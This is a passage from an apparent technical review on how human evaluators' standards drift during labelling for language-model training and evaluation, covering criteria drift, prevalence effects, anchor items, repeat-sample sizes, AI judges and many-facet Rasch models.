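Evidence on changes between sessions is scarce. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. More than a quarter of those did not give enough information to work out the time between repeated judgments, and most of the others repeated items within the same session.

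### Two annotators over three sets of labels

The second annotator in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* used the label "annoying" more often in the second batch than in the first. The hidden repeats did not detect this increase because each batch repeated 40 of its own early items, so no first-batch item appeared again in the second.

The annotators later labelled another set, in which passages from 2026 papers appeared alongside passages that GPT models had written. These are the shares of passages from 2026 papers that each annotator called annoying:

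| | First batch | Second batch | Later set |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 11.5% | 11.6% | 17.9% |
| Second annotator | 5.6% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The first annotator's standards were steady across the two batches and then became stricter. The second annotator's standards became stricter in the second batch but then returned to about their starting level. In the later set, both annotators gave the same label on 80% of hidden repeats, so their self-agreement again did not reveal these changes.

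Each of the three large changes is only about twice its standard error, so any one of them could be due to chance. The second annotator's jump, for example, was from about 14 annoying passages out of 252 in the first batch to about 40 out of 400 in the second. The later set is also harder to compare with the batches, because the GPT-written passages may have changed how the others looked. But both annotators judged the same passages, and one became stricter while the other became more lenient. A difference in the material would more likely have moved them in the same direction.

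### Examination marking and classroom observation

Examination markers and people who observe and score school lessons may apply one marking scheme for days or weeks. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the strictness of essay markers in five successive periods, as part of an experiment on giving them feedback. The markers drifted towards the average, as strict ones tended to become more lenient and lenient ones stricter. Such drift can leave the group's average unchanged even when many individual markers change.

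Random error can look like this convergence. A marker who looks strict in the first period partly because of error in the estimate will probably look closer to average in the next. If that were the whole explanation, other markers would look extreme in later periods, and the estimates would be as spread out at the end as at the start. Real convergence would narrow the spread over the five periods.

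In *Rater effects on essay scoring*, Leckie and Baird (2011) studied the marking of an English essay in England's national tests and found that individual markers' accuracy varied significantly over time. Novices, experienced markers and team leaders were about equally accurate overall, and their accuracy changed in similar ways.

Some evaluators, however, stay equally strict throughout, according to earlier work reviewed in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022). That work includes studies by Hoskens and Wilson and, on classroom observation, by Casabianca and Lockwood. Evaluators who do drift tend to do so gradually, so their strictness in one period is usually close to their strictness in the period before. This fits a changing standard better than pure scatter, which would make strictness vary at random from one period to the next.

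An analysis can easily miss changes like these if it estimates only one average strictness for all the markers in each period, because a marker who becomes half a point stricter cancels out another who becomes half a point more lenient. Uto points out that such a model cannot show how any individual marker changed.

Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019), in *Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program*, looked at changes over a longer period, from one round of a testing programme to another. According to Measurement Incorporated's summary, *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, mathematics marking was relatively stable, while markers became slightly stricter on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others.

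All the drift together changed a student's final score by less than one point, on tests whose score ranges were 432 to 582 points wide. The change was less than a quarter of one percent of the range.

Individual markers may have drifted more than this small effect on final scores suggests. A final score combines many answers, and stricter marking of one trait can offset more lenient marking of another. These shifts would not cancel out for a developer who trains a reward model on separate scores for clarity and accuracy, because a shift in either score would directly affect the training data.

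### Whether evaluators move together

Most of this evidence suggests that evaluators' standards change separately. The essay markers converged from opposite sides, the two annotators moved in opposite directions, and the Duke researchers' individual changes were far larger than any change they shared. There are also signs of small shared shifts, such as the slightly stricter marking of short answers in English. The rise in "both are bad" votes on Arena, described earlier, is a larger shared shift, although newcomers with higher standards could have caused it without any visitor's standards changing.

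Averaging scores across evaluators reduces the effect of independent shifts in their strictness, but not of shifts they share. Suppose each evaluator's strictness shifts independently, with a standard deviation of 1 point on a ten-point scale. If 25 evaluators score every item, the average will typically shift by 0.2 points, and with 100 evaluators it will shift by 0.1. If all the evaluators become 0.5 points stricter, the average falls by 0.5 however many there are.

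Having only one person score each item saves a developer money, but it means that drift does harm even when evaluators' standards shift independently. If one evaluator scores all the medical answers and another scores all the legal ones, the medical answers will appear to have improved when the medical evaluator becomes more lenient. Forced choices between answers would prevent this, but they would not remove the effect of an evaluator changing their criteria.

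In the running example, one evaluator makes all the choices, so averaging across evaluators is not possible. Results are steady before and after the sudden change that follows session 6, which resembles the second annotator's jump between batches. That annotator's rate later returned to about where it began. If the evaluator in the example did the same, A would go back to winning about 70 comparisons in session 11, and a learner that had switched to B would be wrong again.

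## When grading changes the criteria

Evaluators may also change their standards because of what they learn from the outputs. They need criteria to grade, but often discover those criteria by grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this circular dependence "criteria drift" and argued that nobody can fully settle the criteria before looking at outputs. People also tend to count more things as bad when bad cases become rare, and they may judge a learner against its own recent behaviour.

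### The EvalGen study

Shankar and colleagues noticed criteria drift while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The user writes criteria or edits ones that GPT-4 suggests, and the tool generates several candidate checks for each. Meanwhile the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

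Nine practitioners with experience building on language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. A model had extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. One participant switched to judging sentiment instead.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants had a rule that the extracted entities must be proper nouns, and at first they marked an output as bad if even one was not. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

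When the rule changes from "all" to "most", an output with two proper nouns out of three goes from bad to good, while outputs with three or none keep their grades. A forced choice between two outputs would not cancel this effect, because the criteria themselves have changed. Under "all", an output with three proper nouns beats one with two, but under "most" both pass and the evaluator has to choose between them on some other basis.

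Grading also exposed gaps in rules that had seemed clear. Every participant had a rule against hashtags in the output, but they disagreed about how to apply it to a tweet that mentions "#Nike". One participant wanted "Nike" left out altogether, while another wanted it included without the hash sign. A third, who was rethinking the same rule, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Another participant twice marked an output as bad to match earlier grades, without believing it was bad. Labels like these would raise retest agreement even though the evaluator's opinion has changed.

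The study shows that criteria drift happens, but not how often or how fast. It involved nine people and one tool, EvalGen, and Shankar and colleagues did not measure how many grades changed. EvalGen may encourage revision, because it repeatedly prompts users to think about their criteria. The participants were also free to decide what a good output was, whereas a hired evaluator usually applies someone else's guidelines. Nobody returned for a second session, so we can't tell whether the new criteria lasted.

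Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs in front of them. They compare evaluators to courts, which keep facing new cases that raise questions earlier rulings did not answer. The comparison suits a project in which new kinds of output keep arriving. With a fixed pool of outputs, an evaluator should eventually stop encountering surprises, but 40 minutes is too short to show whether the criteria would then stop changing.

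### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

Ten years earlier, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) had described a similar process, which they called concept evolution, in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. A person's idea of a category, such as spam or travel pages, changes while they label examples, and their labels become inconsistent. In five experiments, the researchers studied this process and tested tools that let people group items as they label. People labelled more consistently with these tools than with ordinary labelling, so some of the inconsistency may come from people losing track of earlier decisions rather than finding a better rule.

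Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, separated the two stages more cleanly. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users to write criteria for a model's answers to three prompts in nutrition or mathematics. Participants wrote their first criteria after reading only the prompt, then read three answers and could refine those criteria or add new ones.

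Both experts and lay users added criteria when they found errors or gaps in the answers. One dietitian, for instance, ruled out two diets after a model recommended them. Seeing answers also made the experts pay more attention to presentation. Before reading any, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. The teachers went from no criteria about visual formatting to an average of 1.8.

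Participants also tended to turn features of the answers they had just read into requirements. After reading an answer that opened by saying whether a food was a good choice, one dietitian added a criterion that answers should do this right away. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether criteria drift is partly overfitting, in which evaluators fit their standard too closely to a few examples. They recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them any answers, then letting them review answers for omissions and mistakes.

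The study can't show how much of the change was overfitting. Everyone working on a prompt saw the same three answers, so people may have converged because those answers drew attention to something generally useful, or because they had all seen the same accidental features. Showing different answers to different groups would help separate these explanations. Participants also had more time to think in the second stage, and the study had no comparison group that got the extra time without seeing answers.

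Written criteria can also change through discussion. In *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had worked on teams evaluating language models, then observed four teaching experts as they wrote criteria together. The experts each drafted a list, then spent ten minutes comparing lists and agreeing on vocabulary. They had more trouble deciding how specific the criteria should be. One expert estimated that working alone would have produced two or three criteria instead of the group's seven.

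The group first resisted appointing an administrator to approve changes, then chose one, but its members disagreed about whether this person should make final decisions or only keep the list organized. On teams like this, the official criteria can change because of who has authority, even if no evaluator has changed their mind. Chiang and colleagues observed only one team, whose members had similar backgrounds, and did not measure whether the discussion changed how anyone graded.

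### When bad cases become rare

The mix of cases can move an evaluator's standard even when nobody has discovered a flaw or reworded a rule. In the main experiment of Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue and appeared for half a second each. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, the share from the blue end fell in steps:

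| Dots | Share from the blue end |
|---|---|
| 1–200 | 50% |
| 201–250 | 40% |
| 251–300 | 28% |
| 301–350 | 16% |
| 351–1,000 | 6% |

The group with a stable mix judged each colour the same way at the end as at the start. In the other group, students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called "not blue". The change was largest for colours in the middle of the range.

Levari and colleagues found the same effect when they told students that blue dots would become rarer, and when the share of blue dots dropped all at once. It also appeared when they told students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. The bonus seemed to weaken the effect, but the instruction alone did not. On the study's statistical measure, the effect was 22.0 with neither, 27.8 with the instruction alone, and 15.3 with both. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer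 of the in-between dots blue.

In another version, which is closer to grading text, participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

To represent this effect in the model of one judgement, let strictness depend on recent outputs:

c(t) = c₀ + k · m(t)

Here m(t) is the average quality of recent outputs, c₀ is a constant, and k is how closely the evaluator's bar follows that average. Suppose a model's outputs all improve by two points in quality. If k is 0, the bar stays where it was and more outputs pass. If k is 1, the bar also rises by two points and the same share passes, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would conclude that the model had not improved.

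Arena voters may have seen better models elsewhere and raised their standards, which might help explain the rise in "both are bad" votes.

The dot experiments are strong evidence for the effect in simple judgements made within one sitting. They don't show how large it would be among evaluators comparing long answers, or whether it would persist after a break. Some participants may also have liked to press both buttons fairly often. The warning that blue dots would become rarer makes this less likely, though the habit could have persisted anyway. According to Neuroscience News' *The Problem with Solving Problems*, Gilbert said that awareness alone does not prevent the effect, that nobody yet knows what does, and that institutions may need safeguards against it.

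### When the learner improves

People who train a learner directly often judge it against what it did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, using a virtual dog that had to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Online participants scored each of the dog's steps from −50 to 50, unaware that its behaviour was scripted.

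In the first two rounds, a "bad" dog crossed the forbidden squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the scores participants gave the first step of the detour, which was identical in all three groups. If participants rewarded only improvement, they should have given that step a positive score after bad behaviour, zero after alright behaviour and a negative score after good behaviour.

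| Dog's earlier behaviour | Expected if only improvement counts | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Positive | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | Zero | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Negative | −10.8 | −18 |

A typical participant praised a step if the dog had previously behaved badly, and criticised the same step otherwise. Tiredness could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, but it can't easily explain why people in one group praised a step that people in another group criticised.

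However, the scores do not fit a purely relative standard. Participants criticised the alright dog for repeating its usual route at least as harshly as they criticised the good dog for getting worse. They probably disliked the detour in itself and also gave credit for improvement. Some may have been annoyed that the dog had ignored their earlier feedback. Participants also knew from the start whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", which may have influenced their scores.

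MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback is good teaching. They model it with the advantage function:

advantage of an action = value of the action − average value of the learner's current behaviour

Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The action worth 2 has an advantage of about +1 when the learner nearly always picks the worst action, and about −1 when it nearly always picks the best. A trainer who grades by advantage can therefore reward a halfway step early and discourage it later, and can stop giving feedback once the learner behaves well. This is the case k = 1 in the equation for strictness, where m(t) is the learner's current average.

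TAMER, an earlier algorithm, can misinterpret this feedback because it treats each score as an estimate of a fixed value for the action. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to train a robot to stay still near a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession. When they later gave one small reward for staying still, TAMER lowered its estimate for that action and the robot drove forward. Their own algorithm, COACH, avoids this mistake by making an action more likely after any positive score. It learned five robot behaviours in under two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to use the method.

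Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave suboptimally under three types of feedback, including feedback based on the advantage function. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

### Error or learning?

Whether a developer should correct these changes or keep them depends partly on the concept being judged. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a radiologist should not start calling healthy tissue a tumour when tumours are scarce. Similarly, the label "contains a false medical claim" should keep its meaning as models improve, while "good enough to publish" might reasonably become more demanding.

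The dot experiments support treating a change in standards as an error. The students had learned nothing new about the colour blue, yet their judgements changed even when they were trying to be consistent. Another reason is that criteria can overfit to the answers an evaluator happens to read, and an evaluator who had read other answers might have adopted other criteria. A developer who wants to know whether May's model is better than March's also needs to judge both by one standard. On this view, the earlier standard is the reference, and the developer should correct or discard the later labels.

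The hashtag rule supports treating change as learning. The original rule didn't cover "Nike", so returning to it would not settle the question. Forcing evaluators to stay consistent can also produce grades they don't believe, as it did for the participant who matched earlier grades. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) add in *Revolt* that people often label inconsistently because the guidelines are incomplete. Screening out supposedly poor workers does not fix this, and can lead a developer to reject honest work. If the evaluator has learned something, the developer should have the early labels regraded or give them less weight.

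Feedback that depends on the learner needs different treatment, because early and late scores may both be right for the version of the learner that received them. Praising the detour made sense when the dog was performing badly, but reusing that praise later would mislead a dog that already knew the shortest route. The developer can keep all the scores if each is stored with the version of the learner it was for.

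To tell whether an evaluator's standard changed because they learned something or because the mix of outputs changed, a developer could show them old items again in the original mix. If the standard changed only because bad outputs became rare, it should return to what it was, but an evaluator who had discovered a real flaw would keep marking it down. The dot experiments suggest that a return is plausible, since students used "blue" more narrowly as the share of blue dots rose, but none of these studies tested whether one person's standard returns.

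In the running example, rarer bad cases or an improving learner are unlikely to explain the change after session 6, because all the answers came from the same fixed pool. The evaluator could still have learned from the first 600 comparisons that too much detail makes an answer worse. If so, the last four sessions, which favour B, are the better guide. If the change is an error, the better guide is the first six sessions, which favour A by 420 to 180.

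## Setting up and running a project so that drift shows

In most labelling projects, the evaluators, the outputs and the instructions all change over the same months. If average scores rise, any of the three could be the reason. A developer can separate their effects, but mostly by planning to do so before labelling starts.

### Records, order and old outputs

For every label, the developer should store who gave it, when, and which version of the guidelines applied. Without names, the developer can't tell newcomers with high standards from experienced evaluators who have become stricter, which is one of the doubts about the Arena votes. Without version numbers, a change caused by a new instruction looks like an evaluator's change of mind. These records take almost no effort to keep, but nobody can reconstruct them later. The version number can still mislead, because it shows only which guidelines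 the developer had issued, and an evaluator may go on applying the old ones from memory.

Each evaluator should also see the items in a separate random order. If everyone sees the same order, the effects of an item's position can't be separated from the effects of its content, as happened in Beck and colleagues' study of tweets. Separate orders are easy to produce, although evaluators who jump between topics may work more slowly. Shuffling only helps within a batch, however. If new outputs arrive every week, it can't separate drift between weeks from changes in the outputs.

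The developer should therefore mix some old outputs into each new batch. Suppose a model's outputs averaged 6.0 in March. In May, the new outputs average 6.5 and the March outputs, scored again alongside them, average 5.5. The model has improved by 1.0 points and the evaluators have become 0.5 points stricter, but a developer who scored only the new outputs in May would see a gain of 0.5.

Including old outputs also keeps the mix of good and bad cases steadier. For this reason, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* kept some passages from 2019 in its second batch, although its annotators found almost none of them annoying. Labelling old outputs leaves less of the budget for new ones. The method fails if evaluators can tell old outputs from new ones, for example because an earlier model wrote shorter answers, and favour those that look recent.

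### Anchor items and hidden repeats

An anchor item is an unchanged item that evaluators judge at several points in a project. Anchors spread over months show whether the standard has moved. A hidden repeat is an item that the same evaluator sees twice without being told. If the repeats are a few hours apart, the standard has had little time to move, so they show how much a person's labels vary without drift. A project needs both, since a change in 26 labels out of 100 after a month is little evidence of drift if the evaluator also changes 26 within an afternoon.

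Borderline items make the anchors most sensitive to drift. In the dot experiments described earlier, judgements changed most for colours in the middle of the range. A terrible answer will probably fail under any standard, but a few obvious items are still useful for catching lapses of attention.

The anchors should also be varied. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US government programme that tests school pupils. In 2000, Gary Phillips, the acting head of the National Center for Education Statistics, lost confidence in NAEP's long-term trend in writing because it depended on only five or six test items (Education Week, 2000). Marking may not have caused the problem, but a small set of anchors has the same weakness, because the average moves if evaluators change their minds about one unusual item.

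Memory is the main threat to hidden repeats, because an evaluator who recognises an answer may copy the earlier score, which hides drift. Long gaps between repeats and ordinary-looking items make recognition less likely. If an anchor appears every week, evaluators may also work out that it is a test and take more care over it than over the rest. The anchors would then look stable while the ordinary labels drift. Developers can reduce this risk by rotating a large set of anchors, so that each person sees any one anchor only twice.

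Another option is to split a set of old items at random and have evaluators judge one half in March and the other in May. Nobody sees an item twice, so memory can't interfere, but the halves differ a little in quality and the comparison needs more ratings.

### Overlap between evaluators

Overlap means giving some of the same outputs to two or more evaluators. Without it, a shift in one evaluator's standards can look like a change in the material they label. Suppose Ana and Ben give shared outputs the same scores in March, but Ana's scores are 0.6 points higher than Ben's in May. One of them has drifted, but their scores alone can't show which. If a third evaluator still agrees with Ben, Ana is probably the one who drifted.

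Overlap fails when everyone moves together, because the evaluators continue to agree. Only the anchors would show that shift.

NAEP gives an idea of how much work second scoring takes. According to NCES's *Science Interrater Agreement*, a second person scores 5% of the science answers in large samples and 25% in small ones, and supervisors use the results to monitor the markers. NCES's *Scoring NAEP Science Assessments* reports that 155 markers scored about 4.4 million answers in 2000, so a 5% share would mean about 220,000 second scores. A small project needs a larger share because precision depends mainly on the number of outputs that two people score.

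### How many repeats are enough

The number of repeats depends on how much individual scores vary and how small a shift the developer wants to detect:

repeats needed ≈ 7.85 × (standard deviation of the changes / average shift)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which corresponds to a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. In the Duke study, the change in a person's rating of a repeated item had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points on a 0-to-10 scale. With that much variation, detecting an average shift of 1 point takes about 39 repeated ratings, a shift of 0.5 points takes about 155, and a shift of 0.25 points takes about 620, because halving the shift quadruples the number of ratings needed.

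Splitting the items into halves, so that nobody sees the same item twice, takes more ratings. Individual scores for the control idea in the Duke study had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a shift of 0.5 points could take up to 380 ratings on each date.

If ten evaluators share the 155 repeats, the result is their average shift. Each person has only 15 or 16 repeats, enough to detect an individual shift of about 1.6 points. A developer who wants to detect a 1-point shift in every evaluator needs about 39 repeats from each, or 390 in all.

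For labels with two options, the corresponding formula is

repeats needed ≈ 7.85 × share of labels that change / (shift in the rate)²

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the first annotator switched 7 of 80 repeated items (about 9%) into or out of "annoying". With that much inconsistency, detecting a rise as large as the second annotator's, 4.4 percentage points between batches, would take about 350 repeats. Each annotator had only 40 repeats per batch, so the study would probably have missed the rise even if it had repeated items from one batch in the next.

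The same study included ten hidden repeats in a later set, and the first annotator gave all ten the same label as before. This doesn't rule out substantial inconsistency, because someone who repeats only 74% of their labels would match all ten about one time in 20.

Large changes in forced choices are easier to detect than small ones. In the running example, A's win rate fell from 70% to 40%. Detecting a fall of that size would take about 39 comparisons before and 39 after, while detecting a fall from 70% to 65% would take about 1,370 in each period.

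Frequent checks produce false alarms. A developer who tests 20 evaluators every week at the 5% level will flag about one steady evaluator a week by chance. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, as does waiting to see whether the shift persists the following week.

### Choosing old items without creating false drift

Re-judging equal numbers of items at each score can make a steady standard look as if it has moved, even though it ensures that rare scores are well represented. Suppose 20% of answers deserve to pass, and markers misjudge 10% of the answers that deserve to pass and 10% of those that don't. They will pass 26% of answers, and if they rescored everything by the same standard, they would pass 26% again.

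Now a supervisor picks 50 passes and 50 fails for rescoring. Some of the passes were mistakes, so only about 33 pass again, while about 6 of the fails now pass. The number of passes drops from 50 to 39, and the markers appear stricter, although they haven't changed. If the supervisor had picked 26 passes and 74 fails, matching the original proportions, about 26 would have passed the second time.

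In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) simulated 1,000 data sets for each of 78,750 combinations of conditions. The usual tests for drift raised far too many false alarms when the design took equal numbers of items from each score level. Designs that took items in proportion to the original scores kept false alarms under control, and half-and-half designs fell in between.

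They also found a remedy for projects that need extra examples of rare scores. Some items get a second score during the original period, and the analyst compares those second scores with the later rescoring, separately for each original score level. Both sets are then affected in the same way by first scores that were too high or too low by chance. With this method, false alarms averaged about 2% however the items were chosen, and the tests detected real changes in 75% to 79% of cases on average. The scores came from statistical models, so real markers may be less regular. Still, the result is a reason for developers to collect some second judgements early, before standards drift.

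### Feedback and retraining

Once drift appears, the developer can tell the evaluators. Hoskens and Wilson tried this during essay marking. They gave feedback on the markers' strictness to "table leaders", who interpreted it and reported to the markers. A planned comparison with a control condition failed, they believed because of contamination among the table leaders. This could happen if, for example, leaders who had seen the feedback also changed how they guided the control markers.

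The experiment therefore can't show whether feedback works. Without a sound control group, we also can't know whether the markers would have drifted towards the average anyway. A labelling project could run a cleaner test by randomly assigning whole teams to feedback or no feedback and keeping their leaders separate.

Hoskens and Wilson also found signs that some markers tended to use extreme scores or preferred certain categories. These habits may not change a marker's average strictness. A marker who starts giving 2s instead of 4s and 8s instead of 6s may have the same average as before, so a developer should also compare the spread of anchor scores.

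An evaluator who is told "you are stricter than the others" may move towards the group even if the group is wrong. Feedback about particular anchors also reveals which items are anchors. Anchors used as examples in retraining are no longer a fair test, so the developer needs new ones to check whether the retraining worked.

### Rescoring and relabelling

Feedback can improve only future labels, so old ones need a separate check. NAEP uses "trend scoring", in which markers rescore answers from earlier years to check whether scoring has stayed comparable. In 2020, markers rescored 1,000 answers to each of three reading questions, all written by nine-year-olds in 2012. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* reports that the new score matched the old one for 77%, 93% and 83% of the answers, respectively.

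The 23% of scores that changed on one question do not measure drift, because that question had five score levels while the others had four, and more levels give markers more ways to differ. NCES notes that agreement may vary significantly between questions and should approach 100% on a simple two-point mathematics item. To tell drift from ordinary disagreement, one would need to know how often two markers agreed in 2012 and whether the new scores were mostly higher or mostly lower.

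Drift that looks small can still matter near a cut-off. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* compared school test results with and without an adjustment for the markers. No grade or subject had consistently stricter or more lenient markers, yet the adjustment changed some pupils' proficiency levels in the writing tests. Palermo and colleagues, by contrast, estimated a shift of less than one point. Given these different results, a developer can't assume that drift will cancel out in the final result.

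If drifted labels do affect the result, the developer has several options:

- **Rescore one evaluator's work.** Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* describes answers with expert scores that serve as benchmarks. If a marker does badly on them, supervisors can cancel that marker's scores and have the answers scored again. This suits tasks with a right answer, but for preferences the experts may simply have another standard.
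- **Correct the scores statistically.** The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* includes adjusting scores by the measured drift. It is cheaper than rescoring. Subtracting a constant can undo a change in strictness, but it can't restore a ranking that new criteria have changed.
- **Stop comparing across the change.** When the responses to a question differ between years, NCES may scale that question separately for each year, in effect treating it as two questions. Donoghue and Sgammato add that in extreme cases a testing programme may have to drop the question. A developer who does the same with a criterion such as "clarity" can no longer say whether outputs have become clearer.
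- **Revise the guideline and relabel.** This is the natural response when evaluators have found a real gap in the rules.

Relabelling does not always have to cover everything. When two EvalGen participants relaxed their proper-noun rule from "all" to "most", only outputs that mixed proper nouns with other words could change grade. A developer could relabel those, plus a small random sample of the others to check for unexpected effects. In the running example, though, every comparison sets A against B, so a new guideline to penalise unnecessary detail would mean rechecking all 600 comparisons from the first six sessions.

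### An AI judge as a fixed reference

An AI judge is a language model that scores outputs by written instructions. If the model version, instructions and settings all stay the same, the judge does not tire or learn from one session to the next. Its scores may still vary from run to run, but it can cheaply score every new output as well as the anchors. The gap between its scores and the evaluators' can then act as an alarm:

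| Judge's scores on anchors | Evaluators' scores on anchors | Gap on new outputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Changed | Wider | The evaluators' standard has changed |
| Steady | Steady | Wider | New outputs have features that judge and evaluators value differently |
| Changed | Steady | Wider | The judge's version, instructions or settings have changed |

A wider gap between the evaluators' scores and the judge's doesn't show which are right. Suppose evaluators begin to score long answers 0.8 points lower while the judge's scores stay the same. The evaluators may have found a real fault in long answers that the judge misses, or they may have started skimming, in which case the judge is the better guide. The judge's consistency isn't evidence of accuracy either, because a judge that has always overrated long answers will keep overrating them.

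Changing a judge's instructions can substantially change its labels. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* asked two models, Claude and GPT-6-sol, to pick out sentences in which authors disclaim a stronger reading of their own work. With a broader definition of that category, Claude picked 47 of the same 80 sentences instead of 39, and GPT-6-sol picked 52 instead of 41. The sample deliberately included sentences on which the two models had disagreed, so the effect on ordinary sentences may be smaller. Agreement with one annotator's own labels rose only somewhat, from 0.47 to 0.53 for Claude and from 0.38 to 0.51 for GPT-6-sol, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

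The same data show what might happen if a developer replaced one judge with another. Of 947 sentences, Claude put 147 in the category and GPT-6-sol put 148, but only 129 were on both lists, so the models disagreed about 37. The disagreement rate was about 4% overall but 18% for sentences from GPT-6-sol's own first drafts. A change of judge could therefore shift the results for one model's outputs far more than for another's, and a developer who compared only the two totals would miss this.

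To keep a judge fixed, a developer should store its exact version and full instructions, and run it on the anchors again before relying on a new comparison. The study recorded the names of the OpenAI models it used but not their dated versions, so someone repeating the work could not be sure of getting the same judge. If a judge must be replaced, the old and new judges should first score the same outputs. Donoghue and Sgammato point out that a revised scoring engine raises the same issues as a new group of human markers.

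### When the evaluator is not the source of the label

All these checks assume that the person named in the records made the judgement. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media in September, that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which hired two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that it removes people immediately when it confirms such use. The number of labels that came from AI is unknown.

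A switch like this could happen overnight without showing in the records. It may also improve the usual quality measures. An AI tool may repeat its earlier answers more reliably than a tired person, which raises retest agreement. If the tool resembles the developer's AI judge, the evaluators' answers will move closer to the judge's, and the developer may mistake this for better human work.

Cox reports that reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. According to an internal document, they should not explain their suspicions to the evaluators, because doing so would make AI use easier to hide. These signs are more useful for written feedback than for comparisons, since a click on one of two answers contains no wording or punctuation. Reviewers can still check how fast an evaluator works, but the evaluator can get around this by waiting before clicking.

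Another contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. In the running example, random choices would pull A's win rate towards 50%, but deliberate sabotage could push it below 50%. If the evaluator picked the answer they thought worse in three-quarters of comparisons after session 6, A would win 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40% of them, the same rate as in the example.

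The developer could test for sabotage by adding pairs in which one answer is plainly wrong. An evaluator who had come to prefer brevity would still choose the correct answer, while a saboteur would usually choose the wrong one. An evaluator who had handed the work to an AI tool would probably choose correctly too.

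## Estimating each evaluator's drift from the labels

Anchor items measure drift directly, but they make up a small share of a project's labels. Statistical models can also use the ordinary labels if evaluators label some of the same items. The most developed of these models come from educational measurement and estimate how strict each evaluator is, but measuring changes in attention or criteria requires different models.

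### From one strictness to a strictness for every week

The many-facet Rasch model splits a score into contributions from the output, the evaluator and the rating scale. A facet is anything that can raise or lower a score. The simplest version is

log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = quality of output − strictness of evaluator − step(k)

where step(k) is how hard it is to get from one score level to the next. On a pass-or-fail scale with a step of 0, an output of quality 1 has a 73% chance of passing with an evaluator of strictness 0, and a 50% chance with one of strictness 1.

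The analyst has to estimate the quality of the outputs and the strictness of the evaluators together, because neither is known at the start. This works only if shared outputs link the evaluators. When two evaluators score the same outputs, their scores show how much stricter one is than the other. The analyst can also compare two evaluators who share no outputs if a third evaluator has scored some of the same outputs as each of them.

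Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, fitted the model to scores that 15 people gave to news summaries in an OpenAI study. Three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Adjusting for this changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries. But a model with no evaluator terms also changed the ranking somewhat, so strictness does not explain the whole change. Analysts now fit the same model to AI judges. Sachdeva (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used it on nine language models that labelled hate speech and found that they differed systematically from people in strictness.

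Estimating one fixed strictness for each evaluator is enough to correct for a change of staff. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of its interviews between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored every batch. Another joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower, which hid the agent's improvement. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjusting for who scored each recording, the increase was 0.102 standard deviations a month.

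This version can't show drift, because it gives each person one strictness for the whole project. The next step is to add a time effect that all evaluators share:

log-odds = quality − strictness(evaluator) − time effect(period) − step(k)

The time effect shows whether the group as a whole became stricter, but it can miss individual changes that cancel out, such as those of the strict and lenient essay markers who drifted towards the average.

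A third version gives each evaluator a separate strictness in each period:

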